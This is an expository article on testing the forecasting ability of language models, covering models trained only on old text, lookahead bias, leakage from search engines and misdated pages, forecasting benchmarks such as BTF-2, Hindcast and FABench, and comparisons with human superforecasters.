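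A test with a single answer is much more vulnerable to leaks. With the same made-up figures as in the first section, a success on a clean test favours ability by 50 to 1. A 1.7% chance that the answer leaked reduces this to about 20 to 1, and an 18% chance reduces it to about 3.4 to 1. A famous theory is probably much more likely to leak than the average later event, because later editors had every reason to mention it, and one paragraph in a foreword could give the idea away. Luo and colleagues say a leak-free model is crucial for rediscovering Einstein's theories and for social science that depends on historical accuracy.

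Other tests are less sensitive to a few misdated pages. A mention of computers in a misdated magazine would not teach a model to write a program, since that takes many examples. A study of how most writers used a word in the 1880s would hardly change if 0.05% of the corpus came from later years. But a study of when a word first appeared could give the wrong date because of a single misdated book.

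Before running a test with a single answer, researchers can search the training corpus for that answer and for the names and technical terms that later writers would use to explain it. Outsiders can do this with TypewriterLM because its corpus is public. With talkie, they have to rely on the model's outputs, and a larger version may produce more later information simply because it retains more of its training text.

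## Forecasting with models that stop before the events

Researchers use "forecasting" for three things a language model might do with an event from after its training text ends. It might assign a high likelihood to the words describing the event, give a probability when asked whether the event will happen, or name the event without any hint. The first is the easiest to measure but the weakest evidence of foresight.

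We can score a model trained on text up to 1930 on the sentence "Roosevelt defeats Hoover in the presidential election", which came true in 1932, and on the same sentence with the names swapped. In a made-up example, the true sentence scores 1.20 bits per byte and the false one 1.16. Both would look unsurprising on a chart of events by decade, since they consist of ordinary words and names that were already in the newspapers of 1930. But each sentence is about 50 bytes long, so the gap comes to 0.04 × 50 = 2 bits, and the model gives the false sentence 2² = 4 times the probability of the true one. If these were the only possible outcomes, that would be a forecast of 20% for Roosevelt. The scores still wouldn't show whether the model's answer would include Hoover's defeat if someone asked it what the next few years would bring.

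Even comparing the probabilities a model gives two sentences yields only a rough forecast, because those probabilities depend on how often people write about an event as well as how often it happens. For example, newspapers report bank failures but rarely report that a bank stayed open.

Answers to open questions are hard to score. According to The Decoder, when talkie-1930 was asked about a second world war, it predicted none because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". But its answer also included a warning that a spark could start a conflagration at any moment, and listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy attacked Yugoslavia in 1941. A judge could count these as two successes or count the missed world war as one very large failure, and without a probability there is no way to tell which score is right. Talkie's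 training data also contained some leaked text about the Second World War.

When asked about 2026, talkie described a Europe of a billion people, with steamships that take ten days from London to New York. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so this answer looks more like an imitation of an older book about the future than an extrapolation of 1930 trends.

### Talkie's surprise at later events

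Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", measured talkie's surprisal on each one in bits per byte, and grouped the results by decade. Surprisal rises after the model's 1930 cutoff, most markedly in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. They present this analysis as an early attempt to understand how a vintage model predicts the future.

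We would expect this shape if a model's ability to predict events faded with distance. Text from 1930 contains some information about 1935 but very little about 1965, so the amount can't fall much further after that. However, several other explanations would also fit this shape.

Unfamiliar vocabulary is one reason a model's surprise can rise and then level off for later events, even if the model does no forecasting. A new name such as "Nasser" adds many bits of surprise whether or not the event was predictable. Most politicians and generals of the 1930s had appeared in print by 1930, whereas many of those in the news by 1960 had been children or students then. By the 1970s nearly every name is new, so this effect stops growing. Unfamiliar names also complicate the use of surprise to detect leaks.

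The newspaper's editors chose the events, and the mix of topics also changes over time. An account of a space flight will be harder for an old model to predict than an account of an election, even if the election result was a shock. Leakage could also make the later rise in surprise look steeper, because Talkie's known leaks mostly concern the 1930s and 1940s and would lower its surprise in those decades.

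Writing style is probably less important here, because modern editors described the events of 1850 as well as those of 1950. But it can affect how vintage models score. Luo and colleagues showed this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to an everyday scene. They removed the items that depend on modern knowledge, which hardly changed the scores, and then had Claude rewrite a sample of the rest in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie's rose from 51.2% to 52.3%, which was not significant.

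The usual remedy is to compare the rise with a control model's scores on the same text, an idea that Liu traces to Lazaridou and colleagues. But a modern control such as Llama 3.1 can't separate vocabulary from foresight, because its training data contained both the new words and the events. Swapping names within a sentence, as in the Roosevelt example, would separate them better, because both versions contain the same words.

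### Temporal language models

Levine and colleagues credit the idea for their chart to Calcifer Computing's work on temporal language models, and Luo and colleagues trace it to Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*. Duderstadt and Helm's model, TLM-1, learns from dated documents to do two jobs at once: predicting a document's contents and classifying when it was published. Bayes' rule connects the two:

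$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{date}) = \frac{P(\text{date} \mid \text{text}) \, P(\text{text})}{P(\text{date})}$$

A model that can estimate when a text was written can also help estimate how likely that text was at each date. Duderstadt and Helm built a Bayesian method for querying TLM-1 that tries to separate real change over time from several sources of anachronism. They used it to follow social trends in contemporary American English and to detect words whose meanings had shifted. They also found that the model's internal representations of dates lie along a curve in chronological order. TLM-1 does no forecasting in this work, because its training text covers every period it is queried about.

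Levine and colleagues applied the measure to years after their model's training text ends. Within the training period, a rise in surprise means that the language or its subjects have changed, which is what Duderstadt and Helm wanted to know. After the cutoff, the same rise could mean that the language has changed or that the model failed to anticipate events, and the chart doesn't show which.

### Families with a new cutoff every year

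Economists and finance researchers have built families of models with a new cutoff each year so that they can backtest each model only on news from after its cutoff. They use the 2013 model on the news of 2014, the 2014 model on the news of 2015, and so on.

In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained an early family of twelve models, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, on news articles and on Wikipedia as it stood at the end of each year. They measured how much probability the models gave the names of 310 national leaders around the time the leaders took office, but did not ask the models to forecast outcomes. For comparison, they trained copies of the 2022 model further on older text. These copies still gave the names too much probability two years before the leaders took office, which is more evidence that further training on old text does not make a model forget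 what it learned from newer text.

These models were very weak. All twelve scored about 25% on HellaSwag, the score expected from guessing. On a test of what pronouns refer to, all twelve scored exactly 63.46%, and two of the comparison models scored 36.54%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if one group always answered "yes" and the other always answered "no".

In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained larger families of models and did test their forecasts. They trained a model on text from before 2000, then continued training it on one more year of text at a time, saving a version after each year through 2024. ChronoGPT, the family that generates text, has 1.55 billion parameters. The task was to use each day's news about a company to predict its share return on the next trading day. The model converts the news into a list of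 numbers called an embedding, and a separate regression fitted to past returns uses the embedding to make the forecast. The researchers then simulated buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and betting against the tenth with the lowest.

Finance researchers usually judge such a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by the volatility of that return. Llama 3.1 has five times as many parameters as ChronoGPT and was trained on text up to the end of 2023. From 2008 to mid-2023, ChronoGPT's portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 4.92 and Llama 3.1's had 4.90. The difference is not significant, and He and colleagues conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this task.

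He and colleagues found another sign that lookahead bias was not strong when they tested every yearly version of the model on every period. If the bias had been strong, the 2024 version should have done best in every period, but the version current at the time beat most of the others, including later ones. They suggest that a model from the right year interprets that year's phrases and market stories more accurately.

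The result for StoriesLM makes it harder to call this forecasting. The version that He and colleagues used was trained on text that stops in 1963, yet its portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.42, about 70% of ChronoGPT's. A model that has read nothing about the 45 years before 2008 is unlikely to have much insight into the companies of that year. Most of the score seems to come from telling good news from bad, while the regression adds how recent markets responded to such news.

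He and colleagues also ran a test closer to naming an event. They gave ChronoGPT a list of presidents with the years they took office and had it complete the next name. Its yearly versions were right in 77 of 78 cases from before their cutoffs and in 4 of 78 from after them. The four correct answers after the cutoffs were all Donald Trump's return in 2025. They came from versions dated 2017 to 2020, and his was the last name in the list those versions were given. No version named a future president before his first term. Asked to complete a sentence about the pandemic of 2020, earlier versions offered SARS, Ebola and the Black Death. These failures are not evidence against foresight, because the test was designed to find leaks and nobody in 2010 could have known the word "COVID".

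*DatedGPT* trains models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, sorted by the date a web crawler collected them. A model then labels each of 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. A portfolio based on the labels had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when the previous year's model labeled each headline, and 3.65 when the 2024 model labeled them all.

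Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained the largest of these families, the 4-billion-parameter PIT-4B, on a trillion tokens of web text in date order. They conclude that avoiding lookahead bias means giving up "very little" performance. That is fair for HellaSwag, where the 2024 version scored 72.2% against 76.0% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of the same size. But the gap was wider on easy school science questions (54.4% against 81.8%) and on the average of seven tests (58.1% against 69.2%). Both models had text up to 2024, so the gap presumably comes from the amount and quality of the training rather than from missing recent text.

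The forecasting test uses news from 2014 to May 2020 and trades monthly, after removing what known firm characteristics already explain. ChronoGPT's base version had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7. The PIT-4B versions had ratios between 1.0 and 1.5, close to those of versions trained on text from the whole period. With only about six years of returns, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.4, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

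| Family | Cutoffs | Parameters | Training text | Test | Sharpe ratio with no later text | Sharpe ratio with later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMachineGPT | 2011–2022 | 117M | 2.5B tokens each | Surprise at leaders' names | None | None |
| ChronoGPT | 1999–2024 | 1.55B | 70B tokens to 1999, then yearly additions | Next-day returns, 2008–2023 | 4.92 | 4.90 (Llama 3.1) |
| DatedGPT | 2013–2024 | 1.3B | About 100B tokens each | Next-day returns, 2014–2024 | 3.20 | 3.65 (its 2024 version) |
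| PIT-4B | 2013–2024 | 4B | 1T tokens in date order | Monthly returns, 2014–2020 | About 1.0–1.5 | Similar (its final version) |

The Sharpe ratios in different rows are not comparable. ChronoGPT's base model scores 4.92 in He and colleagues' test, about 0.7 in Kelly and colleagues' and 0.18 in *DatedGPT*. The ratio evidently depends more on whether trading is daily or monthly, and on whether a regression or the model itself interprets the news, than on which model is used.

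### What the gap between two models measures

All these comparisons estimate lookahead bias by subtracting the score of a model with an early cutoff from that of a model that has read about the outcomes. The difference has two parts:

$$S_{\text{later}} - S_{\text{early}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{later}} - S_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{lookahead bias}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{early}})}_{\text{difference in quality}}$$

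Here the clean model is a hypothetical model as capable as the later one but trained on no text from after the forecast date. Nobody has such a model, so the two parts are hard to separate.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which introduced the instruction-trained version of ChronoGPT, recommends comparing it with unrestricted models of similar size and calls the result "a conservative lower bound" for quantifying lookahead bias. This seems backwards if the bound refers to the performance gap between the models. If the early model is also weaker, the gap includes that difference in quality and overstates the bias. The early model's performance does give a lower bound on what a forecaster without lookahead could have achieved.

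The results in *DatedGPT* show how much depends on the choice of comparison. Subtracting the 28.3 basis points of its versions with no later text from the figures for other models on the same headlines gives very different estimates of the bias:

| Comparison model | Return per standard deviation (basis points) | Apparent lookahead bias |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, 2024 version | 33.0 | +4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.5 | +1.2 |
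| Gemma-3-4B-it | 26.1 | −2.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 13.4 | −14.9 |

Knowing the future can't plausibly lower Llama 2's result by almost 15 basis points, so most of that difference must come from how well the models label headlines. Comparing two versions from the same model family is much safer, because they have the same design and were trained on the same amount of text. The match still isn't perfect, since the 2024 version of DatedGPT averages 41.8 on seven standard tests and the 2013 version averages 39.4.

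*DatedGPT* also reports a larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. It comes from a regression of the next day's return on two quantities, the early model's signal and the amount by which the 2024 model's signal differs from it:

$$r = \beta_1 s_{\text{early}} + \beta_2 \,(s_{\text{later}} - s_{\text{early}}) + \text{other terms}$$

A positive β₂ means that the 2024 model's disagreements with the early one help to predict returns, and the paper attributes this to later knowledge. But they would help even without any. Imagine two analysts who read a headline on the day it appears and make independent mistakes. Combining their opinions works better than relying on either. If the true content of the headline and each analyst's error all have a variance of 1, the best prediction from the two signals is

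$$\tfrac{1}{3}(s_1 + s_2) = \tfrac{2}{3}s_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}(s_2 - s_1)$$

so β₂ is one third although neither analyst knows the future. *DatedGPT* argues that better data is an unlikely explanation, because every version had about the same amount of training. That doesn't deal with independent errors, which equally good models would also make. One could find out how much of the premium they explain by training two models with the same early cutoff from different random starting points and running the same regression on them. Until someone does this, the 4.7 basis points is the better estimate.

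Kelly and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared the instruction-trained PIT-4B, using each year's version in turn, with its final version, which was trained on text from the whole period. The yearly versions' portfolio earned 11.3% a year beyond what the returns of the final version's portfolio could explain. In the reverse comparison, the final version's portfolio earned an extra 4.5%. Kelly and colleagues suggest that later text may change a model's embeddings without making them more useful for predicting returns. This fits He and colleagues' finding that the version current at the time usually does best. It also means that a small or negative gap does not prove that the later model had no knowledge of later events to leak.

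### What a full test would need

None of these tests requires a model to give the probability of a stated event, as one would want a forecaster to do. Trading tests offer thousands of cases with a clear outcome for each, but the labels "good", "bad" and "neutral" are not probabilities, and a horizon of a day or a month is too short to test much foresight about the world.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tests present-day models, sets out the basic design. Each question has a past forecast date and a known answer, the forecaster may use only information from before that date, and the date must come after the model's training cutoff. The forecaster gives a probability, and the Brier score measures its error. If an event really has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is

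$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. The benchmark also measures calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bands and comparing the average probability in each band with the share of events that happened. A forecaster can be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones and still be overconfident.

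A tester could give a vintage base model such a test by prompting it with a few answered questions from before the cutoff, followed by the test question, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

The score should also be compared with a base rate, as in Brier's rain example. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this comparison for present-day models. For a 1930 model, a fair base rate would come from the years before 1930, since the share of events that happened afterwards is known only in hindsight.

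The questions would need similar care, because a historian who writes questions about the 1930s from memory will ask about the things that happened. Generating them by rule from the records of 1930 would be better. For example, the rule could be to ask whether each head of government would still be in office in five years, or whether the price of each listed commodity would be higher. Most of the answers would then be unremarkable, as they are in real forecasting.

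The test would also need many questions. If a model beats the base rate by 0.01 on average, and this advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take 400 independent questions to bring the advantage to two standard errors. Commodity prices in the Depression were far from independent, so a test that used them would need more.

Testing forecasts at several horizons requires models with several cutoffs. With talkie alone, a forecast ten years ahead is always for about 1940, and a poor result could mean that foresight fades after ten years or that 1940 was an unusually hard year to predict. Testers could average over different starting years by using Ranke-4B, which has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, or one of the yearly families. They would also need models of several sizes trained on the same text to see whether forecasts improve with scale. Kelly and colleagues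 have models of two sizes, but the larger one was trained on about six times as much text, so an improvement could come from either the size or the extra text.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on a vintage model. The nearest is probably Arunkumar and colleagues' work on economic growth, but they scored how well a model ranked later quarters, not the probabilities it gave. Levine and colleagues say they are still developing ways to measure how forecasts improve with model size and worsen for more distant events. Luo and colleagues list retrospective forecasting as future work.

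The models and questions needed for a modest version of this test already exist. Kelly and colleagues have released their yearly models, and forecasting sites have kept resolved questions from much of the period since 2013. A model with 4 billion parameters might well fail to beat the base rate, but even that would be a result about stated probabilities.

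## Testing modern forecasters on past questions

Researchers routinely test ordinary commercial models with retrospective forecasting, a kind of test that vintage models have not yet been given. The model forecasts the answers to questions that have already resolved, but it may read only news from before a chosen date. Instructions to ignore later knowledge don't work reliably, so the questions must concern events after the model's training cutoff. For a current model, this limits the questions to events from the last few months.

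If the cutoff is accurate, this satisfies the first two of the four conditions. The third is harder to meet than with a vintage model because modern forecasters search the web and may find a page that reports the outcome.

### A lecturers' strike in Nigeria

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) follow two questions from start to finish. Both come from their benchmark, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), which has 1,417 questions from October 2025. One asks whether the union of Nigerian university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between October 15 and December 31. The union had already begun a two-week "warning strike" on October 13. The rules excluded that strike because it started before October 15, and they required an official announcement and two news reports for any new one.

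The benchmark comes with saved copies of web pages, an average of about 10,100 per question. An agent (a model that can use tools over many steps) built on Claude Opus 4.6 searched these copies. In its notes, the agent first treated the warning strike as enough for a "yes", then corrected the mistake. Its final forecast was 72%, mainly because the union had announced an escalation and its president had said the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". He had also said that the union would meet before deciding on a further strike, but the agent left this out of its final reasoning.

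A stronger system, which combines several runs and adjusts for past errors, gave 30%. It gave weight to progress in the negotiations and to the union's habit of allowing a few weeks' grace after suspending a strike. The union suspended the warning strike on October 22 and signed an agreement with the government in December, so the answer was "no". The squared errors are

$$(0.72 - 0)^2 \approx 0.518 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0.30 - 0)^2 = 0.09$$

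One question can't show which forecaster is better, because an event with a true probability of 72% fails to happen 28% of the time. On the 1,367 questions that both completed, the Opus agent had a Brier score of 0.130 and the combined system had 0.119.

### Question sets since 2022

Autocast, an early question set that Evans co-authored in 2022, paired resolved questions with dated news articles. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) gave models web search and compared them with the human forecasters on prediction platforms. They used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, after their models' cutoffs, and relied on dates to keep later articles out of the search results.

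*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) replaced live search with a frozen collection of pages for each question. Its 299 questions soon became too old to test new models, and FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, has since built two larger sets. The third edition, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The price of a bet that pays one dollar if an event happens is roughly the traders' probability for it, so the market provides a human forecast from the same moment as the model's. The model can read only an archive of Reddit posts and comments, and the database checks each item's creation time against the forecast date. The archive consists of monthly copies that nobody edits afterwards.

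*FutureSim* (2026) replays the news day by day, so an agent can revise its forecasts as articles arrive. Agents must give a short answer to each question instead of a probability of "yes", which makes it harder to guess correctly. The best agent was right 25% of the time, and many agents were worse calibrated than a predictor that always gives the same confidence.

The newest set is FABench, from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. All its questions have a forecast date of July 1, 2026. One is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The quarter had already ended, but the statistics office did not publish the estimate until August, so a forecaster in July could not have looked it up.

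| Question set | Questions | What the model may read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-2 | 1,417 | Frozen web pages | Brier score 0.131 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| BTF-3 | 2,386 | Frozen web pages | 0.120 on a similar scale (Claude Opus 5) |
| Hindcast | 216 | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | Brier score 0.179, against 0.234 without Reddit (Qwen3-32B) |
| FutureSim | 330 | News up to the simulated day | 25% of answers correct (best agent) |
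| FABench | 287 | 20.1 million news pages, Wikipedia and screened web search | Brier score about 0.173, against 0.209 without search (GPT-6 Astra) |

The scores in different rows are not comparable, because some question sets are harder than others. In the pool from which Ye and colleagues drew the Hindcast questions, 83% resolved "no", so a forecaster who answered 17% every time would have scored about 0.14. They selected nearly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes, which raises the score for the best constant forecast to about 0.25.

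### Pages that changed after the event

The simplest way to keep later news out is to set a date limit in a search engine. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They searched Google for pages related to 393 resolved Metaculus questions, limited the results to dates before each question opened, and had a model judge what the pages revealed about the answer. At least one page directly gave the answer for 41% of the questions, compared with 55% on DuckDuckGo. The model's labels matched human labels fairly well but were less reliable on borderline pages.

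For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database that was first published in 2017 but included launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that revealed later events only in its "related articles" box, which mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

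A page can reveal an answer by what it leaves out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, one search result was a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which the search had revealed the answer. With only clean pages its Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as with no pages at all. With only the pages that leaked strong evidence, it was 0.108. If leaks helped as much on 41% of a question set and not at all on the rest, the average would fall to

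$$0.41 \times 0.108 + 0.59 \times 0.242 \approx 0.187$$

That improvement of 0.055 is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four agents on BTF-2, which scored 0.131 and 0.165. The improvement would probably be smaller in a real search, where the model would have to find the leaking pages among dozens of clean ones. Leakage was also less common for recent questions. About 46% of the pages Google returned for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

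Some systems search the live web and then remove pages that contain later information. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter, in which 137, or 1.37%, still stated a fact from after the cutoff. An agent reads many results, so a low rate per page can still affect many questions. If leaks were independent, the chance of at least one among 50 results would be

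$$1 - (1 - 0.0137)^{50} \approx 50\%$$

Far fewer than half the questions would have a useful leak, because leaks tend to cluster and many later facts are irrelevant to the question. But the calculation shows why a filter that is right about nearly every page may not be enough.

The filter can also introduce bias. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that frozen pages cut agents off from most of the web, and its system filters live search results instead. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, that filter is given both the question and its answer. In one case it withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. FABench's filter is given neither the question nor the answer and checks only whether the text was public before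 the forecast date. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

FABench also includes a check for whether leaks explain its results. Agents that searched only the archive, which contains nothing captured after the forecast date, got about four fifths of the benefit of searching both the archive and the web. Most of the benefit therefore came from earlier news. The remaining fifth could be due to leakage or to useful pages missing from the archive, but the differences between the search methods were too small to tell which.

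### Search rankings that reflect later interest

A modern search engine may rank pages that later became important at the top, even when the search is limited to old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A person searching in 2018 would probably have seen more about the city itself, which has over ten million people. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, gave results about American politics, a link that few people would have made before the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

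A forecaster can learn from such results which subjects to take seriously, even though they don't state an outcome. Freezing the pages does not remove this bias if a live search engine still chooses among them. FutureSearch's system sends each query to Google and then drops any page it has not saved. FABench ranks the documents in its archive using word counts from that archive, so later interest can't affect the order, but its web searches still depend on a modern engine.

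### Questions written because something happened

A tester who knows the outcomes can also leak them through the choice of questions. According to Paleka and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' set had resolved early, such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Like the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday, it could have resolved early in only one way. Testers can avoid this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

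News reports cause a related problem, because they mostly cover things that happened. One question in Daily Oracle, a benchmark generated from daily news, is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this in October. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that more than 90% of the benchmark's questions are this specific. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

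Question sets built from news articles leave out companies that fail. If a company shuts down in January, journalists stop writing about it, and nobody generates a question about its September revenue. A forecaster working before the shutdown might well have been asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

Hindcast reports that reading Reddit improved the forecasts of eight of nine models. But Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which the Reddit archive contained strong evidence for the side that later won. This excluded questions on which Reddit was silent or misleading, which makes the improvement much less surprising. The result shows that models can use good evidence, but not how much Reddit would help with an ordinary question.

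FABench instead uses events that people were already expecting, found through calendars and news from before the forecast date and markets open at the time. For economic figures, a fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier values. According to the FABench paper, some questions in the first release were written with the outcomes visible. Good safeguards on the news a model reads do not prevent this kind of leak.

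### Cutoffs that are only approximate

Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff to tell users when its information may be out of date, and they don't guarantee that the model has no later information. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and its reply denied any knowledge of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave November 15. The press had already discussed a possible meeting in October, so the date could have been a good guess, but a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

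A new model's training cutoff can be recent enough to make a whole benchmark unusable for it. When Liptay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 on their questions from October 2025, the model, which has a cutoff of January 2026, seemed to use knowledge of later events. The forecast dates and the cutoff are even closer together for BTF-3. Its forecast dates fall in late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5, the best single model on that benchmark, has a cutoff of May 2026.

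FutureSearch therefore ran several checks. It asked Opus 5 about five hard-to-guess events in May, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and the model got none right. The model also missed the winner of April's Masters golf tournament. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that could recall each result 30% of the time would still miss all six about 12% of the time.

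FutureSearch also found that Opus 5 made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models. A check for near-certain forecasts would also miss a partial leak, which can improve a Brier score considerably without making any forecast look suspicious.

A better check compares Opus 5's lead over the other models on questions that resolved at different times. If its training data had included the outcomes, its lead should have been largest on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff. Its lead was slightly smaller on questions that resolved around late May than on those that resolved six weeks later, so a substantial leak of outcomes is unlikely. FutureSearch can't rule out that Opus 5 searched better because its knowledge of the news was more recent. That would be a legitimate advantage, but not necessarily better judgement.

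### Many questions that share one outcome

A thousand questions may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent questions would, because many of their answers can depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American policy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a forecaster who guesses the winner correctly will do well on all of those questions.

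Suppose 100 questions depend entirely on an election with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 to each and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers as if that candidate had a 90% chance. The gambler scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, for an average of 0.41, which is much worse. But if ten gamblers enter and choose at random, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them is right and beats every honest forecaster. The top entry on a leaderboard is therefore not always the best forecaster, even when nobody gambles deliberately.

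Shared outcomes also make the usual margins of error too small. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a correlation of ρ between any two questions, then *n* questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,417 questions and a made-up correlation of only 0.01, this comes to about 93. The margin of error would be nearly four times as wide. On BTF-2, the best agent's lead over the next was 0.012, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.021. That interval comes from resampling questions as if they were independent. With the wider margin, the lead would no longer be significant.

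Nobody has measured this correlation for BTF-2, and it may be lower, since the questions cover subjects from court cases to extreme weather. But they all come from the same three months, so one event could still affect the answers to many of them. Repeating the test with forecast dates in different years would reduce this problem much more than adding questions from the same months.

### Live tests and human forecasters

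A live test asks about events that haven't happened yet, so neither the training data nor the search results can contain the outcome. The tester only has to enforce the deadline. For example, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) excludes any forecast that an agent finished after the deadline, because the agent could have found the answer online by then.

The main drawback is the delay. The same paper reports that FutureX, which releases new questions every week, takes about two weeks to return results. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, lists a system on its main leaderboard only after 50 days.

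ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Its later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close around November 2026. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with the company's own search process.

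The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty so that it can compare people and systems that answered different questions, but it says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more sharply, saying the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment, the company that organises the superforecasters, has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound.

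Metaculus compares people and AI systems more directly, by having them answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. They still did better individually in the summer, when four of the ten beat every bot.

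Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. He works with an AI forecasting company. When he wrote the 2026 piece, a bot was in first place in that summer's Metaculus Cup, which was open to both people and bots.

The best systems are therefore about as accurate as skilled people on the short-range questions in these tests. The choice of system matters a great deal, though, since a team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus tournament scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals.

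People can't forget what happened last year, so testers who want to include them in a replay have to use forecasts recorded at the time, usually market prices. On 54 FABench questions with a Polymarket price, the leading agents did about as well as the market when they could search, and every model did worse without search. The set is too small to show that any agent is better than the market.

Agreement with a market is also poor evidence of skill if the agent can read the price. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system could match the crowd on ForecastBench by finding the crowd's forecast and copying it. FABench blocks pages from known prediction markets, which removes the easiest way to copy, but an agent could still find the odds in news articles. A stricter test would give every system the market price and measure whether it can forecast more accurately than that price.

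### What the speed of a replay buys

FutureSearch uses replays to develop its forecaster and live tournaments to check it. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that testing a change to the system by replay produces about 1,900 scored answers within hours and costs roughly $2,000. A live tournament would take months to produce a few hundred answers, and FutureSearch couldn't rerun the old version on the same questions under the same conditions.

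Testing both versions on the same questions makes small differences detectable. FutureSearch's system led the best single model in its comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003. Halving that margin of error would take four times as many questions. With only a few dozen live questions, almost any two competent systems would be indistinguishable.

Researchers can also use repeated runs to separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. GPT-5.5 did better by 0.009 when FutureSearch ran it with OpenAI's own agent software, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change when it switched to Anthropic's at a similar level of effort. A developer who had tested only GPT-5.5 might have paid to make the same kind of switch for Claude without a significant gain.

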